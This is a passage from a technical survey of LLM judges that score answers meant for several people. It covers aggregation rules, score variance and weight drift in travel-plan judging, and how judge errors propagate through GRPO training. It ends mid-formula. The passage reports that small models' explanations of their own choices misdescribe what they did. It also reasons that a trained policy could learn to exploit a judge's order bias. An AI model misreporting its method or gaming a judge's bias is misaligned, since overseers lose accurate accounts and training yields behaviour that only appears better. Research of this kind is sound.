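A language model that reads several people's wishes and returns one answer has combined them somehow. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes this point about summaries of public opinion, where the model combines text as an aggregation function combines numbers. Several researchers have tried to infer the rule models use by asking them to choose for a group. A judge instead scores an answer that another model wrote, so these studies give indirect evidence about judges.

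Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small open models 1,500 tables of random ratings. Each table showed four people's ratings of 25, 50 or 75 items on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model had to pick a top ten for the group and explain how it had chosen. The researchers scored each list's similarity to the lists produced by four rules, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With 25 items, Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 against the sum of ratings, 0.88 against "most pleasure" (the items with the highest single rating) and 0.82 against least misery. A random list scored about 0.67. Three of the models were generally closest to the sum, while Gemma 3 was closer to most pleasure with 25 and 50 items.

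These scores show only similarity to the rules' lists. A model could reach them without following any of the rules, because an item that everyone likes does well under all four and the lists therefore overlap. The match also weakened as the tables grew. With 75 items, the four models scored between 0.72 and 0.81 against the sum.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to what they had done. Gemma's explanations for 25 items gave averaging as the method 74% of the time, but its lists were closer to most pleasure (0.95) than to the sum (0.91), which gives the same order as the average. The share of Llama's explanations that gave averaging as the method rose from 21% to 74% as the number of items grew from 25 to 75, while its lists moved further from what averaging would give. Mistral's explanations for 75 items gave diversity as an aim 64% of the time, but the items had only numbers and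 no descriptions, so "diversity" had little to refer to. A developer therefore can't learn a judge's rule by asking the judge to explain its score. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters and are old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may describe their methods better.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) asked people and GPT-4 to pick the best compromise in cases where both the sum and the Nash product could be calculated for each option. Even when the same option had the highest sum and the highest Nash product, GPT-4 chose it less often than people did, which suggests that something else influenced its choices.

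The August 2026 audit *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* used much stronger models and an easier task. Two people rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating (the least-misery option). Half of these cases used random ratings from 0 to 10, and half used real film ratings from pairs of people who had seen the same five films. The percentages below are the share of each model's recommendations that went to the option with the highest total. Nearly all the rest went to the least-misery option.

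| Model | Random ratings, no rule given | Film ratings, no rule given | Random ratings, model told to choose a rule | Film ratings, model told to choose a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

Changing the model, the ratings or one sentence of the instructions changed how often the worse-off person was prioritized. GPT-5.6 Sol would look consistently utilitarian in a test that used only random ratings. In one case from the audit, option C had ratings of 1 and 9 and option D had 4 and 4. When told to choose a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

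When the prompt named the rule, the three models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic does not explain these differences. But the task involved only two people and exact ratings, and the models might make more mistakes with a larger group.

The audit also tested how the models responded when told that the users wanted to decide for themselves how to trade off their preferences. In the conflicting cases, the models then almost never made a recommendation. They showed which option each approach would favour and asked the users to choose. That is a good response in a conversation, but a judge in a training loop has nobody to ask and must return a score. Unless the developer chooses a rule for weighing the parties before training, the score will depend on how the judge weighs them by default.

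### A declared rule or a judge with discretion

The main argument for declaring a rule is that other people can check it. Anyone with the utilities and the weights can recompute the score, see who was left worse off by a decision and object to the weights. Forster and colleagues propose voting rules for groups of language-model agents partly for this reason. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes an existing system, the Habermas Machine, that drafts common-ground statements for people who disagree. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, then holds a simulated election. An auditor can compare the predicted rankings with the participants' own and examine the voting rule separately.

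But a rule that suits one group may suit another badly. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) tested a system that chooses the rule afresh for each group. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,152 human assessments of restaurant recommendations for groups, along with a larger model's written explanations of the scores. For a new group, a program works out what each of six rules would recommend. The better of the fine-tuned models scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus, and the program picks the recommendation with the highest average score.

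The researchers then showed 284 people recommendations for fictitious groups of five. Each person saw the results of only one method and rated them as an outsider, from −3 to 3.

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

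The three other fixed rules did worse than these. The differences among all seven methods were statistically significant only for consensus, so the study gives little reason to think that choosing the rule each time beats a good fixed rule on average. There is better evidence that the right rule depends on the group. In groups split into two camps, the model's choices did significantly better than the highest-sum rule on fairness and consensus. The study had only four such groups, and the model chose a different rule for each, so it is hard to say which rule a developer should specify instead.

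In the same study, Llama 3.1 rated almost everything as fair before fine-tuning, which is a reason to be cautious about using an untuned model for this job. Its fairness ratings averaged 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.54, while people's averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 1.74. Fine-tuning brought the spread close to the human one. However, that comparison covers only the overall distribution of ratings, and a model could match it while calling the wrong recommendations unfair.

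Uchoa and colleagues (2026) compared mediation by a language model with numerical aggregation, using invented stakeholders in education whose preferences were on a five-point scale. According to Forster and colleagues, the study found that mediation could favour marginalized groups, while aggregation tended to maximize overall utility. They object that the comparison included only one aggregation rule. This is a serious objection because maximin is also numerical and favours whoever is worst off. The result may be due more to the use of sums than to the use of formulas in general.

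Much of the disagreement is about where context should enter. If X would force department 3 to close a safety programme, a defender of fixed rules can argue that the judge should lower its estimate of X's utility for that department and leave the weights alone. That works for needs that affect how well an allocation serves a department, but less well for claims about what a department is owed, such as "we took the whole of last year's cut". A fixed rule can include some of these claims if people anticipate them. For instance, the committee could reject any allocation that leaves a department below 0.3 and then take the highest sum, which would select Z. A later section examines another attempt to write context into a rule, which makes a party's weight depend on how hard its needs are to meet. Giving the judge discretion is still appealing for claims that nobody anticipated.

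Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, offer a design between the two, for allocating scarce resources. An existing optimization program, the solver, keeps the organization's original objective, and a language model can only add to it. They write the combined objective as

λU − (1 − λ)C

where U is the original measure of benefit, C is the distance between the mix of people served and the mix that the decision-maker wants, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off. The decision-maker states the preference in ordinary language. The model converts it into bonus points for people with certain characteristics, the solver finds the best allocation within the budget, and the model revises the bonuses after seeing how benefit and coverage changed.

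Xiong and Tambe simulated a health programme that could contact up to 400 of 800 mothers in each round. Half of the mothers had low incomes, but they received only 22% of the contacts under the original objective alone. An instruction to favour them raised their share to 75% and reduced the total benefit somewhat. Their method also kept the benefit steadier than an earlier one in which a language model writes the whole reward.

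Because the solver enforces the budget and the original objective stays in the calculation, an auditor can see how much each preference lowers performance on that objective. The choice of trade-off is harder to audit. Xiong and Tambe consider it a benefit that nobody has to specify λ, and their proof that the method reaches an efficient trade-off assumes that the model's reading of the instruction corresponds to some value of λ. Their sample instruction asks the planner to "slightly prefer" certain mothers, but a rise from 22% to 75% is larger than "slightly" suggests. However, a program can print the bonus points, so a manager could see the size of the preference and reduce it before anyone made a call.

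## Why the same plan gets different scores

A judge that sets its own weights may set different ones each time it reads the same request. Zheng and colleagues tested this on group travel plans, and their experiment is the main direct evidence on how consistently LLM judges score answers meant for several people. They conclude that scores become less stable as groups grow, partly because the judge's weights shift. Their data are stronger evidence that scores become less stable than that shifting weights are part of the cause.

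### Sixty plans, 55 variants each

Zheng and colleagues expanded each of five real travel requests into versions for two, three, five and eight travellers. They built three plans for each version, 60 in all. The high-quality plans met all the hard constraints and covered everyone's needs in a balanced way. The medium-quality plans were workable but had one or two compromises or doubtful details, and the low-quality plans broke constraints, included implausible details or had clashing timetables.

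They then made 55 variants of each plan, five for each of 11 kinds of change. A program made seven kinds of change, such as discussing the travellers in a different order, turning prose into bullet points, or changing only the white space and bullet style. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the other four. It paraphrased the text, moved sections on general topics, moved the evidence about underserved travellers, and reversed explanations of trade-offs to put the effect before the cause. It worked from a structured record of the plan's facts, to keep the places, times, prices and satisfied constraints the same in every variant.

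Three judges scored the variants from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and each also scored the unchanged plan five times. Presentation variance is the variance in scores across the 55 variants, and repeat variance is the variance across the five repeats of the unchanged plan. Both are in squared points, so their square roots give a typical deviation in points.

The reordered Fuzhou plan that raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5 was one of these variants. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another of the judges, gave five orders of the three travellers scores between 3.5 and 8.3. Its scores also varied when the input stayed the same, so the order may not account for all of that 4.8-point range.

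For medium- and high-quality plans, the average presentation variance rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight, so the typical deviation grew from about 0.8 points to 1.05. For low-quality plans, the variance fell from 0.86 to 0.25. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the low-quality plans' scores, which averaged about 2.5 to 3.2, were too close to the bottom of the scale to vary much.

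The judges differ widely, which the averages don't show. In the table below, each judge's row gives the average of its published figures for medium- and high-quality plans. The last row gives the published pooled figures, which differ slightly from the averages of the rows above.

| Judge | Presentation variance, 2 travellers | Presentation variance, 8 travellers | Repeat variance, 2 travellers | Repeat variance, 8 travellers |
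|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Gemini accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase in presentation variance, and Qwen's scores were almost as stable with eight travellers as with two.

Repeat variance also grew, so the ratio of pooled presentation variance to repeat variance barely changed, from about 2.7 with two travellers to 2.6 with eight. Zheng and colleagues use the ratio at eight travellers to show that presentation affects scores beyond the judge's own randomness. They are right, but by this measure presentation mattered about as much with two travellers.

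The presentation variance also includes the judge's own randomness, because the judges scored each variant only once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks scored by language models, points out that the noise floor cannot be calculated from a single run per item. Subtracting the variance across the five repeats roughly corrects for this, leaving 0.40 for DeepSeek with two travellers and 0.37 with eight, and 0.26 and 0.24 for Qwen. After the correction, the effect of presentation grew with group size only for Gemini. The correction is crude, because each combination of judge, quality and group size has only five plans, but it makes the growth look more like a property of one judge than of multi-party judging in general.

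Single-user research also finds that judges react differently to the same change. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared ways of prompting judges in several languages. Prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the combination of strategy and judge explained another 5.6%, so measurements on one judge are a poor guide to how another will behave.

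### Scoring the identical answer again

DeepSeek and Qwen did not give the same answer every time at temperature zero, although many developers expect a judge to do so at that setting. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the same problem on single-user chat benchmarks. Four judges on one cloud platform, each with a fixed version and temperature zero, repeated every judgment ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, it flipped about 40% of the time. These flips mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and none of the ten models being assessed went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Ayyagari suspects that the flips come from how cloud servers process requests together, which can change tiny rounding errors, but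 did not test this.

Judges are much less consistent when random sampling is on. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on the same inputs and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 for judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 for comparing chatbot conversations. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent model on both tasks, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversation comparisons.

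Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but losses this small are little evidence that temperature zero reduces accuracy.

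A low temperature cannot remove every kind of inconsistency. Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variance in essay judges' repeated scores, depending on the judge. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a measure of instability in two small models' pairwise preferences hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. For one model, it stayed at about 0.38 on the harder questions.

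### Where the variation enters a score

To explain the variation, Zheng and colleagues treat a judge's score as a weighted sum with errors in it. As before, wᵢ is the weight that traveller i should have and uᵢ is that traveller's true utility. The judge's weight is off by a drift ηᵢ, its estimate of the utility is off by an error δᵢ, and a residual ε covers everything else:

score = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

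Multiplying out the brackets gives five parts:

score = Σ wᵢuᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ + Σ ηᵢuᵢ + Σ ηᵢδᵢ + ε

- Σ wᵢuᵢ is the score the developer wants.
- Σ wᵢδᵢ is estimation error. The judge misjudges how well the plan suits someone, and the mistake counts in proportion to that person's weight.
- Σ ηᵢuᵢ is the effect of weight drift. The judge counts someone more or less than it should.
- Σ ηᵢδᵢ is the combined effect of drift and estimation error, and is small when both are small.
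- ε is any change in the overall score that has nothing to do with a particular traveller, such as a better impression of a tidier plan.

The intended score is a fixed number for a given plan, so only the other four parts vary. If the errors average zero, if drift, estimation error and the residual are independent of one another, and if the judge's errors about different travellers are also independent, their variances simply add:

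Var(score) = Σ wᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε)

The assumption that errors average zero ignores constant bias. If the judge gave the photographer half her proper weight on every call, scoring the plan again or rewording it would never reveal the error.

Drift has no effect when everyone is equally satisfied. The weights always add up to 1, so whatever one traveller gains, the others lose, and the drifts add up to zero. Subtracting the average utility ū from everyone's utility therefore leaves the drift term unchanged:

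Σ ηᵢuᵢ = Σ ηᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

If all the utilities are equal, every bracket on the right is zero. Suppose that 0.05 of the weight moves from the first of two travellers to the second. If both have a utility of 7, the score stays at 7. If the first has a utility of 8 and the second has a utility of 2, the score falls by 0.05 × (8 − 2) = 0.3.

For larger groups, Zheng and colleagues assume that every traveller's weight drifts by the same typical amount and that every pair of drifts has the same covariance. Because the n drifts always sum to zero, the variance of their sum is zero too, so n Var(η) + n(n − 1) Cov = 0, and each covariance must be −Var(η)/(n − 1). Substituting this into the variance of Σ ηᵢuᵢ gives

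Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) = n²/(n − 1) × Var(η) × Var(u)

where Var(u) measures how much the travellers' utilities differ from one another under the plan. With two travellers, this reduces to Var(η) times the squared gap between them, which matches the example.

By a rough calculation, drift would add slightly less variance in groups of eight than in pairs if utilities were equally spread out. The factor n²/(n − 1) rises from 4 for two travellers to about 9 for eight, but the average weight per person falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Zheng and colleagues measured drift at 5.0% of a weight in pairs and 10.6% in groups of eight, which are absolute drifts of 0.025 and 0.013. The formula then gives 0.0025 × Var(u) for two travellers and 0.0016 × Var(u) for eight. The larger shifts they observed in big groups probably come from greater differences in satisfaction, since it is easier to please two people equally than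 eight.

### A case with five travellers

Zheng and colleagues give the full calculation for one variant of a plan for five people. Gemini assigned each traveller a weight and a satisfaction score, and a program combined them. Each traveller's reference is the average weight Gemini gave them across all variants of the plan.

| Traveller | Weight this time | Average weight | Change | Satisfaction | Effect on score |
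|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.126 | −0.027 | 8 | −0.212 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.139 | −0.040 | 8 | −0.316 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.228 | +0.072 | 1 | +0.072 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.251 | +0.049 | 2 | +0.098 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.255 | −0.055 | 6 | −0.330 |

The effects add up to −0.69. Gemini would have given this variant about 4.4 points with its average weights, but gave it 3.7 with the weights it used. It put more weight than average on the two worst-served travellers and less on the three better-served ones, which lowered the score even though the satisfaction scores in the calculation are the same.

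Zheng and colleagues built this plan to be high-quality, so it should have met every hard constraint and served the group in a balanced way. But Gemini gave it satisfaction scores of 1 and 2 for two of the five travellers. Either the plan was worse than intended or Gemini badly misjudged it. If those two scores had been 8, the same change in weights would have moved the total by only about 0.1. A large error in estimating satisfaction can therefore create the differences between travellers that make the total sensitive to drift in the weights, so the two problems are harder to separate in practice than in the formula.

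### How much of the variation is weight drift

Repeating this calculation for every plan shows how much drift matters overall. The two middle columns give the size of the shift caused by drift as a percentage of the standard deviation of scores across variants of the same plan.

| Travellers | Average shift | 95th percentile of shifts | Share of score variance due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
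| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 5.3% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize the shifts, but the last column shows that drift never explains more than 7.4% of the variance. These findings are consistent because variance is the square of the standard deviation. If drift accounts for 5.3% of the variance, its standard deviation is √0.053, or 23%, of the total standard deviation. With a typical shift of that size, it is unsurprising that one in twenty exceeds 38%. Weight drift is thus a minor source of variation on average, but it occasionally moves a score noticeably.

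Zheng and colleagues say that dividing by this standard deviation makes the shifts comparable to the reward differences that GRPO uses. That is doubtful, because the standard deviation measures how much one plan's score varies with its wording, whereas GRPO compares different plans. For eight travellers, their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so the average shift is about 0.11 points and the 95th percentile about 0.28. Whether 0.28 points is a lot depends on how far apart the competing plans' scores are.

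These measurements cover only weights that Gemini wrote down. Under holistic scoring the judge does not state its weights, and they might drift more as a result. A holistic judge might also score its general impression of a plan without weighing the travellers in any stable sense, in which case the variation would belong in the residual. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities directly, but comparing the scoring formats gives some clues.

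### Which formats are more stable

Zheng and colleagues gave the same variants to Gemini in four formats: holistic scoring, the rubric, the checklist, and decomposed scoring. In decomposed scoring, the judge scores each traveller separately and also sets the weights. They then recalculated the decomposed scores with equal weights, which required no new judgments. Gemini's repeat variance was zero, so all the variance below comes from presentation. The figures cover medium- and high-quality plans, and growth is the variance for eight travellers divided by the variance for two.

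| Format | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| Decomposed, judge sets weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Decomposed, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

Holistic scoring looks worst when formats are compared by how much their score variation grew, partly because it was the most stable format for two travellers. For eight travellers, it was still more stable than the checklist.

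For eight travellers, switching from holistic scoring to decomposed scoring with equal weights cuts the variance by 0.85, from 1.57 to 0.72. Asking about each traveller separately, without fixing the weights, accounts for 0.61 of that reduction. Setting the weights equal accounts for the other 0.24. This second step isolates the effect of weighting better than any other comparison in the study, because the satisfaction scores are identical in both rows.

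The rubric's results also count against weight drift as the main explanation. The rubric lets Gemini decide how much weight each traveller gets, yet its growth was 1.18, about the same as for decomposed scoring with equal weights. If drift in those hidden weights caused most of the instability, the rubric should have done worse. It seems more likely that answering narrower questions made the judge more consistent, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

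Errors that affect all travellers at once may explain more. If Gemini's errors about different travellers were independent and of constant size, an equal-weight average over eight people would have a quarter of the variance of an average over two. Instead, the variance rose slightly, from 0.60 with two travellers to 0.72 with eight. Larger individual errors are an unlikely cause, because the satisfaction scores varied less relative to their mean with eight travellers (0.18) than with two (0.24). Some wordings probably led Gemini to give every traveller higher or lower scores, so its errors were not independent.

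The checklist also suggests that the judge's answers change together, since unrelated errors would mostly cancel out. For eight travellers it has 24 questions on hard constraints, which carry the highest weight, so changing one answer can move the final score by at most 0.375 points. A variance of 2.22 means a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and a shift of that size would require at least four answers to change in the same direction.

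A format that produces stable scores may still fail to distinguish good plans from mediocre ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, addresses this by combining changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases, with rewrites that clearly violate the rubric and should change the verdict. A fair comparison of the travel formats would need both kinds of change, because a judge with twice the variance could still be better if it separated good plans from mediocre ones three times as well.

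The rubric's stability also doesn't show how conflicts between travellers should be resolved. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses a travel-planning example to show that a list of criteria may not determine a winner when no rule resolves conflicts between the criteria. A judge that picks a winner anyway has added a value judgment of its own, which the paper calls "silent value completion". Zheng and colleagues' rubric similarly lacks a rule for conflicts between travellers, and a judge could resolve them the same way every time and so look perfectly stable.

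Developers have less to gain from rewording the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared paraphrased instructions on six features, including length, syntax and how they described the judge's role. None of the features consistently raised agreement between models. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing only the rating scale could shift ten reasoning models' measured bias by up to 0.93 points when the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff still consider LLM judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

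### How far the travel results can be trusted

The thousands of scores cover only 60 plans, all from five requests, so one unusual request could change the average for a whole group size. A plan for eight people also usually has more text and more constraints than a plan for two, so Gemini may have become less stable because the plans were longer or more complicated, regardless of group size. The study has no plans for a single traveller. Comparing an eight-person plan with an equally long and demanding plan for one person would help separate these explanations.

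The variants are another weak point because DeepSeek, one of the judges, wrote four of the 11 kinds of variant, and Zheng and colleagues report no human check that the content stayed the same. A rewrite that made a compromise sound more serious would deserve a different score. But the variants made by a program also changed scores. Across all judges and quality levels, changing the order in which the plan covered eight travellers produced a variance of 0.85, and changing only white space, bullets and emphasis produced 0.52, compared with 0.34 for exact repeats.

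Zheng and colleagues argue that the instability is specific to having several parties, because changes to how a plan presents its travellers had the largest effects in big groups. The evidence for this is weak. With eight travellers, an ordinary paraphrase produced a variance of 0.84, almost the same as reordering the travellers. From two travellers to eight, the variance from paraphrasing grew by 1.23, about the same as for reversing the explanations of trade-offs (1.24) and more than for moving the evidence about underserved travellers (1.18). The variance across exact repeats grew by 1.33, more than for any of these three changes.

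The way a plan was presented changed the scores from all three judges, including one that always gave the same score to the same input. When Gemini gave each plan a single overall score, the effect was much larger with eight travellers than with two. Scoring each traveller separately reduced it. Fixed weights remove drift by design, but drift was a small part of the measured variance.

There is independent evidence that the order of the parties matters. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four older models for the fairest way to divide a few goods among three people. The models chose allocations rather than scoring them, but they were told exactly how much each person valued each good, so they did not have to estimate anyone's satisfaction from text. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same allocation in 77% of its answers. When the researchers listed the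 same three people in a different order, that share fell by 73 percentage points. When they shuffled both the people and the goods, it was only one point below the original.

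## How judge errors change what the model learns

Under GRPO, an error cancels out when it is the same for every plan in a group, but not when it affects only one plan. If a judge scores just one plan a point too low, training can make that plan less likely when it should have made it more likely.

### The chance of a push in the right direction

Zheng and colleagues calculate how often random errors reverse a push. Let Δ be the true gap between a plan's quality and its group's mean, and give each score an independent error ξ with variance σ². The training program then works with

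observed gap = Δ + (ξ − ξ̄)

where ξ̄ is the group's mean error. A plan's own error is part of that mean, so subtracting the mean removes a little of it. In a group of G plans, the plan's own error keeps a weight of 1 − 1/G and each of the other G − 1 errors enters with a weight of 1/G. The error in the gap therefore has variance

(1 − 1/G)²σ² + (G − 1)σ²/G² = σ²(1 − 1/G)

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the observed gap has the correct sign with probability Φ(|Δ| / (σ√(1 − 1/G))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. For a plan exactly one standard deviation from the mean in true quality, the formula becomes

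P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true gaps divided by σ².

The presentation variances from the previous section (0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight) can serve as estimates of σ². Zheng and colleagues do not report how much a policy's plans differ in true quality, so the table shows results for several values of this spread, with G = 8.

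| Standard deviation of true quality | Correct sign, error variance 0.59 | Correct sign, error variance 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | over 99% | 98% |
| 1 point | 92% | 85% |
| 0.5 points | 76% | 69% |
| 0.25 points | 64% | 60% |

A coin toss would get 50%. The lower rows probably matter more late in training, when a policy's plans may have become more alike.

Most plans lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so judges get their direction wrong more often than they would for a plan one standard deviation away. If the true gaps are also normally distributed, judges in the one-point row get the direction right for about 80% of all plans with two travellers and 75% with eight.

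If every pair of a judge's errors in the group has correlation ρ, the shared part cancels and the variance in the gap falls to σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/G). With ρ = 0.5, the 85% in the table rises to 93%. It is therefore doubtful that correlation between errors on the same request makes the formula a best case, as Zheng and colleagues argue. Correlated errors do harm when some plans in a group share an error that the others don't have, as happens when a judge has a systematic bias. Zheng and colleagues also cite such biases, which are a more serious reason to treat the formula as a best case.

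They also show that if weight drift were the main source of error and did not shrink, the probability would fall towards one half as the number of travellers grows. This limit does not describe the judges they measured, because drift was only a small part of the variance in their data.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Suppose a group has eight equally good plans, and the judge adds half a point whenever a plan starts by discussing the traveller who cannot hike. Four plans do this and score 6.5, while the others score 6.0. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the four plans with the bonus get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update therefore depends only on the order of discussion. A bonus of 0.05 points would have produced the same advantages, because nothing else separates the plans' scores.

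Random errors also move the policy when plans are equally good, but the direction varies. If every score also has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the average scores of the two sets of four has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, which can easily hide the half-point bonus. Averaging over 100 groups reduces that standard deviation to 0.07, one-seventh of the bonus. Training does much of this averaging because it adds up many small updates, so independent errors mostly slow learning, while the bonus continues to move the policy in the same direction.

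A judge can also be consistently wrong about substance. If it always shifts its estimates for the photographer towards a typical score, as in the earlier example, it will score the popular plan above the quiet one, and the policy will learn to neglect her.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove such errors, since Gemini-3-Flash's scores still depended on the order of the travellers at that setting. The policy controls that order, so it could learn to use whichever one scores best. That depends on whether the same kind of order scores best across requests, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. If Gemini tended to give higher scores to plans that begin with the traveller who has the strictest needs, the policy could learn to put that traveller first in every plan. If the best-scoring order varied haphazardly between requests, the errors would act much like random noise, although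 a policy trained many times on one request might still learn which order scores best for it. No multi-party training experiment covered here tests for either outcome, so it remains an inference that a policy would learn to exploit the order effect.

### What repeated scoring and panels remove

Averaging repeated calls reduces only errors that change between calls, so the gain depends on the judge. With eight travellers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores had a presentation variance of 1.27. Its repeat variance can account for about 0.90 of that. Averaging four scores per plan would cut the total to 0.37 + 0.90/4, or about 0.60. Under the assumptions of the table's one-point row, the chance of a correct sign would rise from 83% to 92%. Gemini's presentation variance was 1.57 and its repeat variance was zero, so its chance would stay at 80% after any number of calls.

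Calling the judge repeatedly also leaves its typical weighting in place. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the average of many calls converges on that weighting, which may not be the one the developer intended. A program could instead shuffle the travellers' sections before each call, which should average out the effect of their order. This only works for features a program can change without altering the plan.

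An ensemble averages the scores of several different judges. If each of K judges has error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges leaves 67% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. The ensemble's bias is the average of the judges' biases, so if three judges add 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points for mentioning a certain traveller first, the ensemble adds 0.4.

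Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, provide evidence on how often judges share mistakes. They collected 931 recorded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on a phone, and people labelled each one a success or a failure. At least four of five judging methods were wrong on 48 attempts when the methods used GPT-5-mini and on 78 when they used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only 22 attempts were in both groups. In these shared errors, the GPT-5-mini judges mostly rejected successes (30 of 48), while the Qwen judges mostly accepted failures (71 of 78). Combining different models should therefore help more than combining different prompts for one model, but even a mixed ensemble would probably get most of the 22 wrong.

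In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several models assess a pair of answers independently, then discuss any disagreement. If they still disagree, a final judge decides. Qian and colleagues argue that this reduces the biases of individual models but costs too much to run on a large scale, so they trained one 14-billion-parameter model to write out the whole discussion itself. It chose the better answer in 74.5% of cases on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, compared with 67.1% for the best other model they tested. The trained model still showed position bias. In about 17% of the JudgeBench comparisons, its verdict did not change as it should have when the two answers swapped places.

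The method also relies on labels that multi-party tasks lack. Qian and colleagues started with 20,000 comparisons labelled by people and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the label. If the panel judged all 20,000, it agreed with people less than half the time, although it could declare a tie. With group plans, a developer would have no labels for detecting a mistake shared by the whole panel. Zheng and colleagues add that a debate between judges still ends with someone choosing how much weight to give each traveller, unless the developer has made that a separate step.

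### When one party's scores vary more

Even accurate scores can give one party most of the influence over an update. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) study GRPO with a sum of several rewards, and their analysis also applies to a sum of travellers' utilities. In this invented group of four plans, the standard deviation of utilities is 3 for the photographer and 0.5 for the traveller who cannot hike.

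| Plan | Photographer | Cannot hike | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage with each traveller rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 15 | +0.82 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 10 | −0.82 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 16 | +1.15 | +2 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 9 | −1.15 | −2 |

The two travellers' rewards have equal weight in the sum, but the sign of each advantage always matches the photographer's preference. Ichihara and colleagues prove that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Here the correlation is 0.99 for the photographer and 0.16 for the other traveller.

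Conflict makes this worse. For two rewards, the general formula is

correlation with advantage = (σᵢ² + covariance) / (σ × σᵢ)

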